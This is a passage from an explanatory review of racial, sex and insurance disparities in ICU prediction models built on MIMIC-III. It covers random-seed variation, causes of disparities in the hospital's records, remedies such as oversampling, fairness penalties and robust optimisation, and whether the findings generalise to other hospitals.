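| Other upper respiratory disease | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

For mortality, discarding the weaker models removed about nine-tenths of the range. The remaining differences are smaller than the standard error of 0.07 to 0.09 that comes from having only about seven deaths among Asian patients. Among good mortality models, the seed seems to matter less than which patients were in the test set. The ranges in the last column may be somewhat too narrow because they come from fewer models.

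### Are the models different, or are the groups too small?

Small groups could explain variation between seeds even though all the models were tested on the same patients, because equally good models make different mistakes. Suppose that each retraining gave every patient who died an independent 30% chance of being flagged. True recall would be 30% for every seed, but measured recall would vary between seeds by as much as the sampling error calculated earlier, a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for White patients and 17 for the seven Asian patients who died. Real models agree with each other more than this, so the actual spread should be smaller, but it would still be much wider for the smaller group.

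Amir and colleagues used two checks to separate this effect from real differences between models. In one, they compared each seed's group gaps on the validation data with its gaps on the test data. If a seed had produced a model that was truly worse for Black patients, the gap should have appeared in both datasets. In most tasks, they found no correlation between the validation and test gaps, or a very weak one.

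The other check, described earlier, was to cut every group to the size of the smallest (95 patients in the phenotype tasks). Results for the large groups then varied about as much as those for the small ones. The small number of minority patients is therefore enough to explain the wider spread in their results, without assuming that the model learns less stable patterns for them.

This is good evidence against trusting a gap from a single run, but it doesn't show that all seeds are equally fair. A weak correlation is also what one would expect if real differences existed and small samples hid them. If the true gaps varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, and small samples added independent noise of 0.06 to each dataset, the correlation would be only

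0.03² / (0.03² + 0.06²) = 0.2

Cutting the large groups down has the same limitation, since it makes real differences harder to see in every group.

The checks also don't show whether the models are biased on average. Amir and colleagues conclude that classifiers trained on MIMIC-III are often biased, and they suggest that the best models do well for some groups at the expense of others. Averaging over 1,000 seeds removes most of the randomness of training, but if the 95 Asian patients in the test set were unusually hard to diagnose, all 1,000 models would tend to show the same gap.

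*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* reports an even weaker correlation between datasets, though it compares types of model rather than seeds. It ranked 158 groups of intensive care patients by how much a random forest and a logistic regression differed in AUROC. The ranking on validation data had a correlation of 0.032 with a closely related ranking on test data.

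### A way to separate the two

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times and split its test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so a seed's advantage on one set of images barely carried over to the other.

Jordan also derives an estimate of how much the true error rate varies between runs:

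true variance = n/(n − 1) × [variance of the measured error rate − (1/n²) × sum of each case's variance]

Here n is the number of test cases, and a case's variance is ε(1 − ε), where ε is the share of runs that misclassify it. The second term in the brackets is the variation that independent mistakes alone would produce. For the image classifier, the measured standard deviation was 0.15 points and the estimated true standard deviation was 0.033 points.

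The formula also applies to recall, with n as the number of deaths. In the example of seven deaths, independent mistakes give a variance of 0.03. If the measured standard deviation of recall between seeds were 20 points instead of 17, the estimated true variance would be 7/6 × (0.04 − 0.03) = 0.012, a standard deviation of about 11 points. An estimate from seven deaths would be very uncertain, but for women or White patients the calculation could resolve much of what the two checks do not.

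### Can researchers choose a fairer seed?

Amir and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement from using validation data to pick a seed that would reduce gaps without losing accuracy. They tried three rules: choose the seed with the highest average AUROC across groups, the one with the smallest average group difference, or the one with the best overall AUROC after subtracting that difference. The result is unsurprising because gaps on validation data barely predict those on test data.

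Legal scholars and computer scientists have applied the same idea to lending, hiring and housing, where US law can hold a company liable for rejecting an equally effective but less discriminatory method. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) works out when a company can reasonably stop retraining its model. On credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th brought gains of only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models.

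Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) find in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that searching for the fairest of many equally accurate models improves fairness far more than picking one at random. But their theory covers every possible set of predictions with the required accuracy, including some that no ordinary training method would produce.

The gain must also hold for new people. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out that someone can almost always construct a model that looks accurate and fair on data already collected. In their tests, randomly generated alternatives sometimes reduced disparity on new data without making the model less useful. They measured the gap in the share of people selected, which uses everyone in a group. A recall gap in MIMIC-III uses only the patients who died, so a search there is much more likely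 to pick a model whose gap is small by chance.

### Repeating *Hurtful Words* with 100 seeds

Amir and colleagues also repeated about half of the 57 tasks of Zhang and colleagues, using the original code and 100 seeds. They report 29 tasks in their text but 28 in their table. The larger number better fits the description of the tasks as mortality plus 28 diagnosis tasks based on one early note. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the recall results across seeds.

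| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap | Share of those favouring the group |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 67.8% ± 25.2 |
| White | 2.5 ± 1.5 | 93.0% ± 22.0 |
| Black | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 37.9% ± 21.2 |
| Hispanic | 5.1 ± 1.6 | 8.4% ± 10.9 |
| Asian | 6.1 ± 1.5 | 53.6% ± 15.8 |
| Other ethnicity | 10.0 ± 1.7 | 6.0% ± 4.9 |
| Medicare | 15.0 ± 2.0 | 93.8% ± 9.5 |
| Private insurance | 7.1 ± 1.4 | 10.5% ± 9.0 |
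| Medicaid | 9.0 ± 1.7 | 8.7% ± 7.8 |

The insurance gaps hardly depend on the random seed. Recall for Medicare patients was significantly different in about half of the tasks, nearly always in their favour. Moving that count two standard deviations either way would still give 11 to 19 tasks with a significant difference. Recall was also consistently lower for patients of "other" ethnicity.

The result for sex is much less stable. Chance would produce about 1.5 significant gaps in 29 tasks, not far below the observed average of 3.0. With so few gaps, most could easily favour men under one seed and women under another. Zhang and colleagues' single run found 13 recall gaps between the sexes in 57 tasks. Either about ten of those gaps were in the half of the tasks that nobody repeated, or that run was unusual.

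The number of recall gaps fell from 13 to nine after they tried to hide sex from the model, but the repeated runs suggest that the choice of seed alone could explain a fall of that size. If the count varies between seeds in the other tasks as much as it does in the repeated ones, the difference between two runs that differ only in seed would have a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 to 3.4 tasks.

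Amir and colleagues report that, across random seeds, the number of tasks with a significant gap varies by up to two, and the share of those tasks favouring a group varies by up to 31 percentage points. However, the largest standard deviation in their table is 2.6 tasks, for Medicare's specificity gap. The 31 points come from the gap in how often Asian patients were flagged, which was significant in only 2.3 tasks on average. With two or three tasks, one gap changing direction moves the share by 33 to 50 points, so the 31-point figure is a poor guide to the size of any disparity.

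These standard deviations probably understate how much the results would vary if the whole experiment were repeated. Zhang and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed, so a new seed changed only the small network that makes the final prediction. Training the language model on the notes again could add variation.

### Did the training setup exaggerate the spread?

In the main experiment with 1,000 pairs of seeds, some models had an AUROC of around 0.4, which is worse than guessing. For shock, the models formed two distinct clusters, one good and one poor. Something evidently went wrong in many of the runs.

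The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, is a likely cause. Amir and colleagues used 0.01 because it gave the best average validation performance. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) uses 0.00002, the default recommended by BERT's developers, which is 500 times smaller. It also reports no instability in the smaller standard version of BERT, the size on which ClinicalBERT is based. Jordan found that doubling the best learning rate for the image classifier raised the estimated true variance between runs about fivefold, although the measured spread barely changed.

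The paper doesn't make it entirely clear whether training changed all of ClinicalBERT or only the added layer. A learning rate of 0.01 would be unremarkable if only the added layer was trained, but in that case different seeds should have produced nearly the same model. When Jordan repeatedly trained a simple linear model, its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 points. Either way, an AUROC of 0.4 suggests failed training rather than ordinary variation between seeds.

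The spread across all 1,000 pairs is probably wider than a careful researcher would see. The comparison of near-best models is more informative because it excludes the failures, though a high learning rate could also have made those models differ more than usual. Repeating the experiment with a standard learning rate would show how much the high rate contributed.

### Seeds in other kinds of data

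Studies with larger test groups show that training randomness can change the actual gap between groups. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recognition model with six seeds. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds, while the bootstrap interval for one run was only 1.76 points wide. When they enlarged a separate test set of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval for the gap became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22, so small samples can't explain that spread. More varied training data reduced the effect of the seed but didn't remove it.

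Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, used census data and photographs of faces to study why gaps vary between training runs. Over 50 runs, changing only the order of the training data moved the gaps between men and women about as much as changing all the sources of randomness together, while changing only the starting weights had little effect. Predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable. Amir and colleagues varied the same two seeds but did not report their effects separately.

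Starting weights can change a model's measured accuracy. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical imaging models in sets of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Accuracy within a set differed by up to 16%, but in the main experiments only two of 1,000 models were statistically distinguishable from the best in their set. Validation performance again predicted test performance poorly. The study did not compare demographic groups.

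The seed has little effect on other models. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran a procedure based on logistic regression with 20 seeds, and none of the results by gender changed. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that seeds mattered little compared with the choice of method, except in a dataset with 400 test cases. Most ethnic minority groups in MIMIC-III have fewer test cases than that.

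### What should a study report?

A study that makes a claim about a method should train it with several seeds and report the average gap, its standard deviation across seeds, and a bootstrap interval over test patients. Ginjala and colleagues are right not to combine the standard deviation with the bootstrap interval, because training more models makes the average over seeds more precise, but only more patients can reduce the uncertainty from a small test group.

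*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) shows a compact way to report variation across seeds. It trains a model with each of five seeds, calculates a bootstrap interval for the change in each gap for every seed, and counts how many intervals include zero. But all five runs use the same 1,000 test documents, so significant results from different seeds are not independent confirmations.

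*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* also uses five seeds, but each seed changes the split between training and test patients as well as the randomness in training. The standard deviation combines both sources of uncertainty, so a reader can't tell whether more training runs or more patients would reduce it.

Training with several seeds does not show how much the results depend on which patients were in the training data. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* recommends retraining on bootstrap samples of that data to show this, and warns that models built on small datasets vary most.

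The number of seeds needed to compare two methods depends on the size of the difference between them. If results have a standard deviation of σ between seeds, two single runs must differ by about 2.77σ to be distinguishable from seed variation, and detecting a true difference d with 80% power takes about 15.7 × σ²/d² seeds per method. In the repetition of *Hurtful Words*, the number of tasks with a significant recall gap between men and women had a σ of 1.2. Single runs of two methods would therefore have to differ by more than three tasks, and showing that one method removes one significant gap would take about 23 seeds per method.

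## What causes the differences, and does changing the training remove them?

Some gaps persist however many seeds a researcher tries. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen and colleagues give a method for tracing such gaps to their source. They imagine training the same kind of model on many different samples of patients, and they divide each group's average error into noise (N), bias (B) and variance (V). The expected gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

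|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

| Part | What it measures | What would shrink it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | How often the best possible prediction from the available data is wrong | Recording more about each patient |
| Bias | How often the usual prediction (the one most of the trained models make) differs from the best possible one | A more flexible type of model |
| Variance | How often a single trained model departs from the usual prediction | More training patients |

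Suppose that 30% of the patients with a certain record die. The best prediction for all of them is survival, and its 30% error is noise. If four in five training samples produce a model that predicts survival, the bias is zero and the variance is 20%. The average error is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. This is less than the 50% that adding noise and variance would give, because a model that predicts death is still right for the 30% who die. The full formula therefore multiplies the noise by a weight, here 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

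A remedy for one part may not reduce another. The benchmark's mortality model has no age input, which is probably why it underestimates risk for Medicare patients. In this scheme that error is noise, and training on more patients without their ages would not remove it. Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between two groups, eliminating the expected gap requires either collecting more information or accepting a model that does worse than it could for at least one group.

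To judge whether more patients would help, they train on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training patients and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the number of patients halves the part of the error that more data can remove. In census data on income, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. The fitted curves suggest that a gap of about four percentage points would remain however large the sample.

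### Predicting deaths from the notes of 25,879 patients

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words in notes from the first 48 hours of 25,879 adults' ICU stays in MIMIC-III. The model's AUROC was 0.81. They measured error as the average distance between a patient's risk score and the outcome (0 or 1), a version of the zero-one loss that uses the scores directly. Error was highest for patients of "other" ethnicity and lowest for Hispanic patients.

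"Other" patients also had the highest death rate, 18.4%, and Hispanic patients the lowest, 10.3%. A model that gave every patient their group's death rate as a score would have an error of 0.30 for "other" patients and 0.18 for Hispanic patients. The direction of this gap is therefore not evidence that the notes of "other" patients are less informative.

Death rates can't explain all of the differences. Black patients' death rate was 10.9%, close to the Hispanic rate, but the two groups' errors were very different. This could reflect a real difference in noise or variance, or it could be chance, since the Hispanic group had only about 86 deaths. When Chen and colleagues looked at missed deaths and false alarms separately, most groups' intervals overlapped. The exception was Asian patients, who had many false alarms and few missed deaths, as expected when a group's scores are high relative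 to a shared threshold.

As the training set grew, error fell in every group and some gaps between groups narrowed, so variance caused part of those gaps. The article estimates noise for the income data but not for MIMIC-III, so it is unclear how much of any ethnic gap in the notes model comes from each of the three sources.

They also sorted the notes into 50 topics and compared error rates within each. The table shows five topics, labeled based on their most typical words.

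| Topic | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 21.6% | 25.4% | 12.3% | 30.2% | 18.5% |
| Lymphoma and bone marrow transplant | 34.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 26.0% |
| Arteries and aneurysms | 5.4% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 20.4% | 10.0% |
| Bowel and abdominal surgery | 16.6% | 11.8% | 5.7% | 26.8% | 13.2% |
| Pacemakers | 8.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 13.8% | 10.1% |

The range of error rates among cancer patients, from 12% to 30%, is the article's most striking result on MIMIC-III, but also among the least certain. The first four topics are in the table because, out of 50, their error rates varied most between groups, and picking the largest differences exaggerates them. The ranking of groups also changes between related illnesses. Hispanic patients have the lowest error rate for cancer and the highest for lymphoma, while Black patients have the second highest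 for cancer and the lowest for lymphoma. If the topic scores in the 2019 article on the same patients apply here, the cancer text about Hispanic patients amounts to no more than about 30 patients' worth of notes.

For cancer patients, the learning curves suggested that more data might not reduce error for every group. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend adding laboratory results and a fuller medical history. MIMIC-III contains some of this information, but a model that uses only notes leaves it out.

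### Causes in the records

Chen and colleagues say that this analysis assumes the recorded outcomes are correct and does not address errors in them. But many of the suspected causes of disparity lie in how the hospital produced its records, including those outcomes.

| Possible cause | Shown in MIMIC-III? | Distorts the model? | Distorts the measured outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal testing | Yes, though the reason is unclear | Yes, through its inputs | Not deaths, but possibly diagnoses |
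| Pulse oximeters that misread darker skin | No, too few paired readings | Yes, through its inputs | Not deaths, but possibly diagnoses |
| Missing or wrong billing codes | Not by group | Yes, it learns from them | Yes |
| Missed deaths after discharge | Suspected, not confirmed | Yes, if it predicts later deaths | Yes, for later deaths |
| Unequal treatment and trust | Yes, in end-of-life care | Yes, through inputs and outcomes | It can change what happens to the patient, and where |

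### Who is tested, and how researchers fill the blanks

In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022), Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted laboratory tests for 36,296 MIMIC-III adults who survived at least 24 hours after admission to intensive care. The table gives averages for the first day, and all the differences are statistically significant.

| Groups compared | Test orders | Distinct tests, out of 67 |
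|---|---|---|
| Black / all others | 5.24 / 5.86 | 40.94 / 40.52 |
| Women / men | 5.54 / 6.03 | 40.75 / 40.41 |
| Public / private insurance | 5.67 / 6.11 | 40.46 / 40.75 |
| Died by the eighth day / survived | 7.57 / 5.68 | 37.22 / 40.80 |

Black patients had about 11% fewer orders than others but almost the same variety of tests, so a model's latest information on them is on average slightly older. Staff order more tests for patients who go on to die, and Black patients in MIMIC-III die less often than White patients, so a difference in severity might explain the lower number of orders. Severity explains the other two comparisons less easily. In the benchmark data, women die slightly more often than men, and publicly insured patients die considerably more often than privately insured ones, but women and publicly insured patients had fewer orders. The groups could still differ in their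 reasons for admission, which the study didn't adjust for.

Jeanselme and colleagues describe three ways a group can end up with more missing values. Its members may have poorer access to care. Doctors may follow guidelines that recommend testing for symptoms typical of another group. Or doctors may order a test, or record its result, only when they expect something abnormal. The records alone can't show which of these happened.

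A model needs a value for every measurement, so the benchmark's method assigns a normal blood pH to a patient whose pH nobody measured. This is sensible if staff skipped the test because the patient looked well, but it hides the patient's risk if staff overlooked them.

To see how much the choice matters, Jeanselme and colleagues predicted death within the next seven days from the most recent laboratory values, using logistic regression and four ways of filling the blanks:

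- the median of all patients, which gave an AUROC of 0.748
- multiple imputation, which predicts each missing value from the patient's other values, repeats this to make ten completed datasets and averages the resulting predictions (0.742)
- multiple imputation that also uses the patient's group (0.738)
- the same, plus markers showing which values were missing (0.786)

They then supposed that a hospital could give extra care to the 30% of patients with the highest scores. Adding group membership to multiple imputation barely changed the overall AUROC, but it halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap in missed deaths between them and everyone else. For sex, the same method produced the smallest gap in missed deaths of the four methods.

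The test set was a tenth of the patients, so it probably had about 300 Black patients, of whom fewer than 30 died. The gap in missed deaths could have doubled because of a few patients. The change in priority is more convincing because it is based on all 300.

In simulations with one minority patient for every hundred others, no method of filling in missing values was best for the minority under all three explanations for why the values were missing. Using group membership helped when the cause was poor access to care and hurt when the cause was ill-fitting guidelines. Researchers who don't know why values are missing therefore can't pick the fairest method in advance, and Jeanselme and colleagues recommend reporting results under several methods.

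### A device that misreads oxygen

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining light through the skin. Several studies have found it less accurate for patients with darker skin. The dangerous error, called hidden hypoxemia, is an oxygen saturation reading of 88% or more when a blood sample gives less than 88%. Oxygen saturation is one of the benchmark's 17 inputs, so a falsely high reading would make a patient look healthier in the data the model uses.

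MIMIC-III is poorly suited to measuring this error. *BOLD* (Matos, Struja and colleagues, 2024) combined three intensive care databases, paired arterial blood samples with oximeter readings taken in the preceding five minutes, and kept the first pair from each admission. Only 740 of the 49,099 pairs came from MIMIC-III, including 590 from White, 42 from Black, 20 from Hispanic and 16 from Asian patients.

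Selection bias is another problem. When Matos and colleagues applied these criteria to the MIMIC databases, they excluded a larger share of minority patients than of White patients, perhaps because staff draw arterial blood from minority patients less often. If doctors mostly order the blood test when the oximeter reading already looks wrong, the pairs will miss many cases of hidden hypoxemia. The databases also don't record skin tone, and the ethnicity field is a crude substitute for it.

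The likely effect on a model depends on the kind of error. If the device read two points too high for every Black patient, the model would underestimate their risk. It would still rank Black patients correctly against each other, so the group's AUROC would hardly change. Errors that vary from patient to patient would lower AUROC as well.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

No published study seems to have checked how often the billing codes behind the phenotype task are wrong for each ethnic group in MIMIC-III. Jeanselme and colleagues chose to predict death partly because misdiagnosis is less likely to make that label wrong.

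Unequal coding can hide a real gap between groups or create a false one. In the hypothetical example below, each group has 100 patients with a disease and 900 without it. The hospital codes every case in Group A but only 60 of the 100 in Group B. Group B appears twice, once with a model that misses most of the uncoded patients and once with a model that detects the disease equally well in everyone.

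| | Group A | Group B, model overlooks uncoded patients | Group B, model equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, coded and flagged | 80 | 48 | 48 |
| Ill, not coded but flagged | 0 | 12 | 32 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| True recall | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Recall according to the codes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| True precision | 47% | 40% | 47% |
| Precision according to the codes | 47% | 32% | 28% |

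In the middle column, the true recall gap is 20 points, but the codes show none. In the last column, the model is equally good for both groups, but scoring it against the codes counts 32 correct flags as false alarms, which makes it look much less precise for Group B. Adding test patients would reduce the random error in these results but would not correct them.

An oximeter error could produce the middle column's pattern. If a falsely high reading led staff to miss respiratory failure, the diagnosis would be missing from the bill, and the same reading would lead the model to predict low risk. The incorrect prediction would match the incomplete bill and so appear correct.

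Records of deaths after discharge may have a similar weakness if, as *EHR Safari* suggests, Social Security records miss more deaths among Black patients. If one death in ten were missing, Black patients' true one-year mortality would be 16.9%, not the recorded 15.2%. A model that predicted the true rate would appear to overestimate their risk by 1.7 points, and recalibrating it to match the records would make it less accurate. The in-hospital mortality task avoids this problem.

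### Treatment and trust

Accurate records can still reflect unequal care. *Racial Disparities and Mistrust in End-of-Life Care* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2018) found that racial differences in end-of-life care known from earlier research also appear in MIMIC-III. The companion paper, *Modeling Mistrust in End-of-Life Care* (2018), reports that Black patients received invasive treatments for longer, in some cases significantly so.

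Boag and colleagues suspected that mistrust between patients and staff was one reason for the differences. They built several mistrust scores from clinical notes and coded details of how patients and staff interacted. One score uses the coded details to predict whether a patient will fail to comply with care. Differences in end-of-life care were larger between patients with high and low mistrust scores than between Black and White patients. Most of the scores were significantly higher for Black patients.

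These scores are only indirect evidence of what patients felt. Staff wrote the notes and decided whom to describe as noncompliant, so a high score may partly reflect the staff's attitude to the patient.

Treatment decisions can affect even in-hospital mortality, the most reliable outcome in the database. A patient who is discharged to hospice and dies a week later counts as a survivor, while an equally ill patient who stays on a ventilator and dies in the unit counts as a death. If Black patients continue invasive treatment more often than White patients, their relative in-hospital mortality would be higher than illness severity alone would explain. A model trained on these outcomes would learn patterns in how the hospital treats patients as well as the patients' risks.

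Adding the mistrust scores improved predictions of in-hospital death, of patients leaving against medical advice and of decisions such as "do not resuscitate". In Chen and colleagues' terms, the scores reduced noise. But better overall prediction doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between groups.

### Copying the records of patients who died

Most proposed remedies change the training and leave the records as they are. For example, Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training to try to keep their notes model from using patients' sex. Another remedy is to train the model on more examples of the patients it tends to miss.

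Afrose, Song and colleagues tested this on the benchmark's mortality task in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*. To build a model for Black patients, they started with the full training set and added copies of the records of Black patients who died. They trained one model without copies and 19 with increasing numbers of them. On the validation data, they adjusted each model's scores to match observed death rates and chose a threshold using all patients. They then took the three models with the highest average of recall and specificity and picked the one with the largest area under the precision-recall curve for Black patients. A hospital would use that model only for Black patients.

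Before correction, recall was 0.61 overall, 0.50 for Black patients and 0.83 for Hispanic patients. The method raised recall by 6% to 38% in the four groups that the article highlights: Black patients, Asian patients, people under 30 and people aged 90 or over. These percentages are relative, so the article counts the oldest group's rise from 0.51 to 0.66 as a 29% gain.

The test set is small for such claims. When two models are tested on the same patients, a simple sign test gives p < 0.05 only if the new model catches at least six deaths that the old one missed and misses none that the old one caught. The benchmark's test set has about 30 deaths among Black patients, so recall would have to rise by at least 20 points. Even the largest gain reported for any group, 38%, would raise recall for Black patients only from 0.50 to 0.69, or 19 points. For the oldest group, a 15-point gain means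 catching about five more of roughly 36 deaths. Afrose and colleagues average over three training runs, but all three use the same test patients, so the average doesn't show whether the gain would appear in new patients.

The article also reports larger gains, of 163% for Black patients and 200% for people under 30. These are harder to interpret because the uncorrected model in that comparison uses a separate threshold for each group, chosen from a small number of validation patients. If the corrected model's recall for Black patients was between 0.53 and 0.69, the separate threshold must have cut the uncorrected model's recall from 0.50 to between 0.20 and 0.26. The badly chosen threshold therefore lowered recall by more than the correction raised it.

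It is also unclear whether the copies teach the model anything specific to a group. Adding 19 copies of each death would raise a group's death rate in the training data from 9% to 66%. This raises the model's scores, which increases both recall and false alarms. Among people under 30, the added false alarms lowered the average of recall and specificity. For Hispanic and Asian patients, the model trained with copies of Black patients' deaths had higher recall than the models made for those two groups. This would be surprising if the method worked by teaching the model how illness looks in a particular group.

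The study's measure of fairness is the highest group recall divided by the lowest. For ethnicity, this was 0.83 / 0.50 = 1.66 before correction, but the 0.83 comes from only about eight deaths. The corrected models reduced ratios of this kind by 15% to 24% across the tasks shown. Some of the original ratio was probably due to chance, so a new set of models would tend to have a smaller one even without the correction.

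### Penalties for unequal scores

Another approach adds a penalty to the loss function whenever groups receive different scores. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah minimize

average loss + λR

where R measures how far the groups' score distributions differ and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They compare the scores of all patients (for demographic parity), of patients with the outcome (equal opportunity), or of patients with and without it separately (equalized odds). They try ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10.

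Of the study's 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute, 12 come from MIMIC-III. They pair each of four outcomes (death in hospital, death in the ICU, an ICU stay of more than three days and an ICU stay of more than seven days) with age, sex and ethnicity. The cohort has 26,170 patients. Few patients in the smaller ethnic groups had these outcomes, so the study compares 18,531 White patients, of whom 9.0% died in hospital, with 7,639 others, of whom 10.6% did.

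The penalties usually made scores more similar across groups, as intended. But with few exceptions, the equal opportunity and equalized odds penalties made performance steadily worse in every group as λ increased, and calibration usually worsened too. The demographic parity penalty had more varied effects. In Stanford data on readmission, it raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. The article describes these trends across all its databases and illustrates them with Stanford data, but shows the MIMIC-III effects only in appendix charts.

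The ranges in those charts come from ten models tested on the same patients, so they don't show how much the results would vary with different test patients. The MIMIC-III test set is 10% of the cohort, with about 166 deaths among White patients and 81 among the others. A small loss or gain in one outcome could be chance, but the same decline across many outcomes and three databases is less likely to be. *An Empirical Characterization* notes that imposing fairness as a strict constraint might reduce performance less than penalizing unfairness does.

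The White–other comparison is flawed in MIMIC-III because many of the "other" patients have no recorded race, and those patients die unusually often. A penalty for demographic parity would push their scores down towards White patients' scores, even though their risk is higher. This would make the model less accurate for some of the sickest patients without helping any identifiable ethnic group.

### Training for the group with the worst result

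Equalizing a model's performance across groups can mean making it worse for the better-served group. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2022), led by Pfohl, instead tests methods that try to improve performance for whichever group is doing worst. Its main method, distributionally robust optimization, gives each group a weight in the loss function. After each training step, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's current loss and η controls how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If two groups have losses of 0.3 and 0.4 and η is 1, the second group's weight grows by about 10% relative to the first's at each step.

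A high loss doesn't always mean poor service. If a model knows nothing but a group's death rate p, its loss is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With the benchmark's death rates, this baseline loss is 0.31 for Black patients, 0.38 for White patients and 0.44 for all other patients combined. A method that weights groups by their loss would therefore tend to give Black patients the least weight, because a smaller share of them die. The study also tests versions that subtract this baseline or use each group's AUROC to set the weights.

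The researchers used the 21,139 patients in the MIMIC-III benchmark, added age and sex to the inputs, and kept a quarter of the patients for testing. They compared five versions of the weighting method with ordinary training on all patients, separate models for each group, equal sampling of groups, and choosing the model with the best result for the worst-off group. Ordinary training did best overall, for the worst-off group and for every group by age, sex and ethnicity. The result was the same for 30,680 patients in the eICU database.

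The test set would include about 46 deaths among Black patients. For an improvement to be significant under the sign test above, a method would have to correctly predict at least six more of them, raising recall by 13 percentage points. The study instead compares AUROC, calibration and loss, using 1,000 bootstrap samples, but acknowledges that it may lack the power to detect differences in small groups. The MIMIC-III result is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

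The benefits were small in Stanford data on 212,140 admissions, which allow a finer comparison. Choosing models by their AUROC in the worst-performing group raised AUROC by 0.013 for patients of "other" race (95% interval 0.0025 to 0.027) and by 0.007 for women. With so many methods, groups and measures compared, a few intervals would exclude zero by chance.

Separate models for each group fail more clearly. *A comparison of approaches* found no general benefit from them. Afrose and colleagues report that a model trained only on one group's patients was worse on almost every measure, and Chen and colleagues saw error rise in both groups when they trained separate models. A small group seems to gain more from patterns shared across all patients than it loses by being outnumbered.

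### Results from 2025 and 2026

The MIMIC-IV studies described earlier don't show that reweighting or case-based prompting removes the disparities, because each method could make a model look fairer while it missed more deaths among Black patients.

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, argue that equal recall across groups is a limited guide to fairness and that patients' outcomes matter at least as much. They study UTICalc, a calculator already in use for estimating the risk of a urinary tract infection. A revision meant to make it fairer across racial groups brought the groups' recall closer together. They use a decision tree to combine the calculator's predictions with the value of each possible result of testing and treatment.

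For now, the evidence favours better data over new training methods. Chen and colleagues and *A comparison of approaches* both recommend adding patients from the groups in question or collecting more informative measurements. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, so it can't supply more patients, but researchers could still add inputs that the benchmark leaves out. Age is the obvious first addition, followed by laboratory tests other than glucose and pH.

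## Do the results hold for other hospitals and later years?

A disparity measured in MIMIC-III describes one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The same model may have a different disparity at another hospital, or at the same hospital today, depending on who the patients are, how they reached intensive care and what has changed since.

### One hospital's patients

Small community hospitals send difficult cases to large teaching hospitals such as Beth Israel Deaconess. Of the 43,005 intensive care patients that *MIMIC-IF* selected from *MIMIC-IV*, 22% had been transferred from another hospital, and these patients accounted for 28% of the deaths.

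The hospital's patients are also less diverse than the country. Hispanic people made up about 16% of the US population in the 2010 census but only 3% of patients in the benchmark's mortality task. The corresponding figures are about 13% and 8% for Black people and 5% and 2% for Asian people. Some of the difference is expected, since intensive care patients are older than the general population and some minority patients have no recorded race. But ICU patients at Stanford, another teaching hospital, are much more diverse.

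Findings about insurance are probably the hardest to transfer. States set many of the eligibility rules for Medicaid, and Massachusetts has long covered more people than most states. Medicaid patients in Boston are therefore a different group from those in Texas, where many people with similar incomes have no insurance.

### Who reaches intensive care?

To enter MIMIC-III, a person has to reach the hospital, and a doctor has to decide that they need an ICU bed. If doctors make that decision differently for different groups, this can create a gap in the model's performance between those groups that the model itself didn't cause.

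Suppose patients have a 2%, 10% or 40% risk of death, and a model predicts each patient's risk correctly. Doctors admit 500 Group A patients at each risk level to intensive care. They admit 500 Group B patients at each of the two higher levels and send those with a 2% risk to an ordinary ward.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| ICU patients | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 260 | 250 |
| Death rate | 17% | 25% |
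| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The model's risk estimates are equally accurate for every patient, but Group B includes no mild cases for it to rank below the patients who die. A hospital with more ICU beds would admit more mild cases, which could shrink or eliminate the gap in ranking accuracy between the groups.

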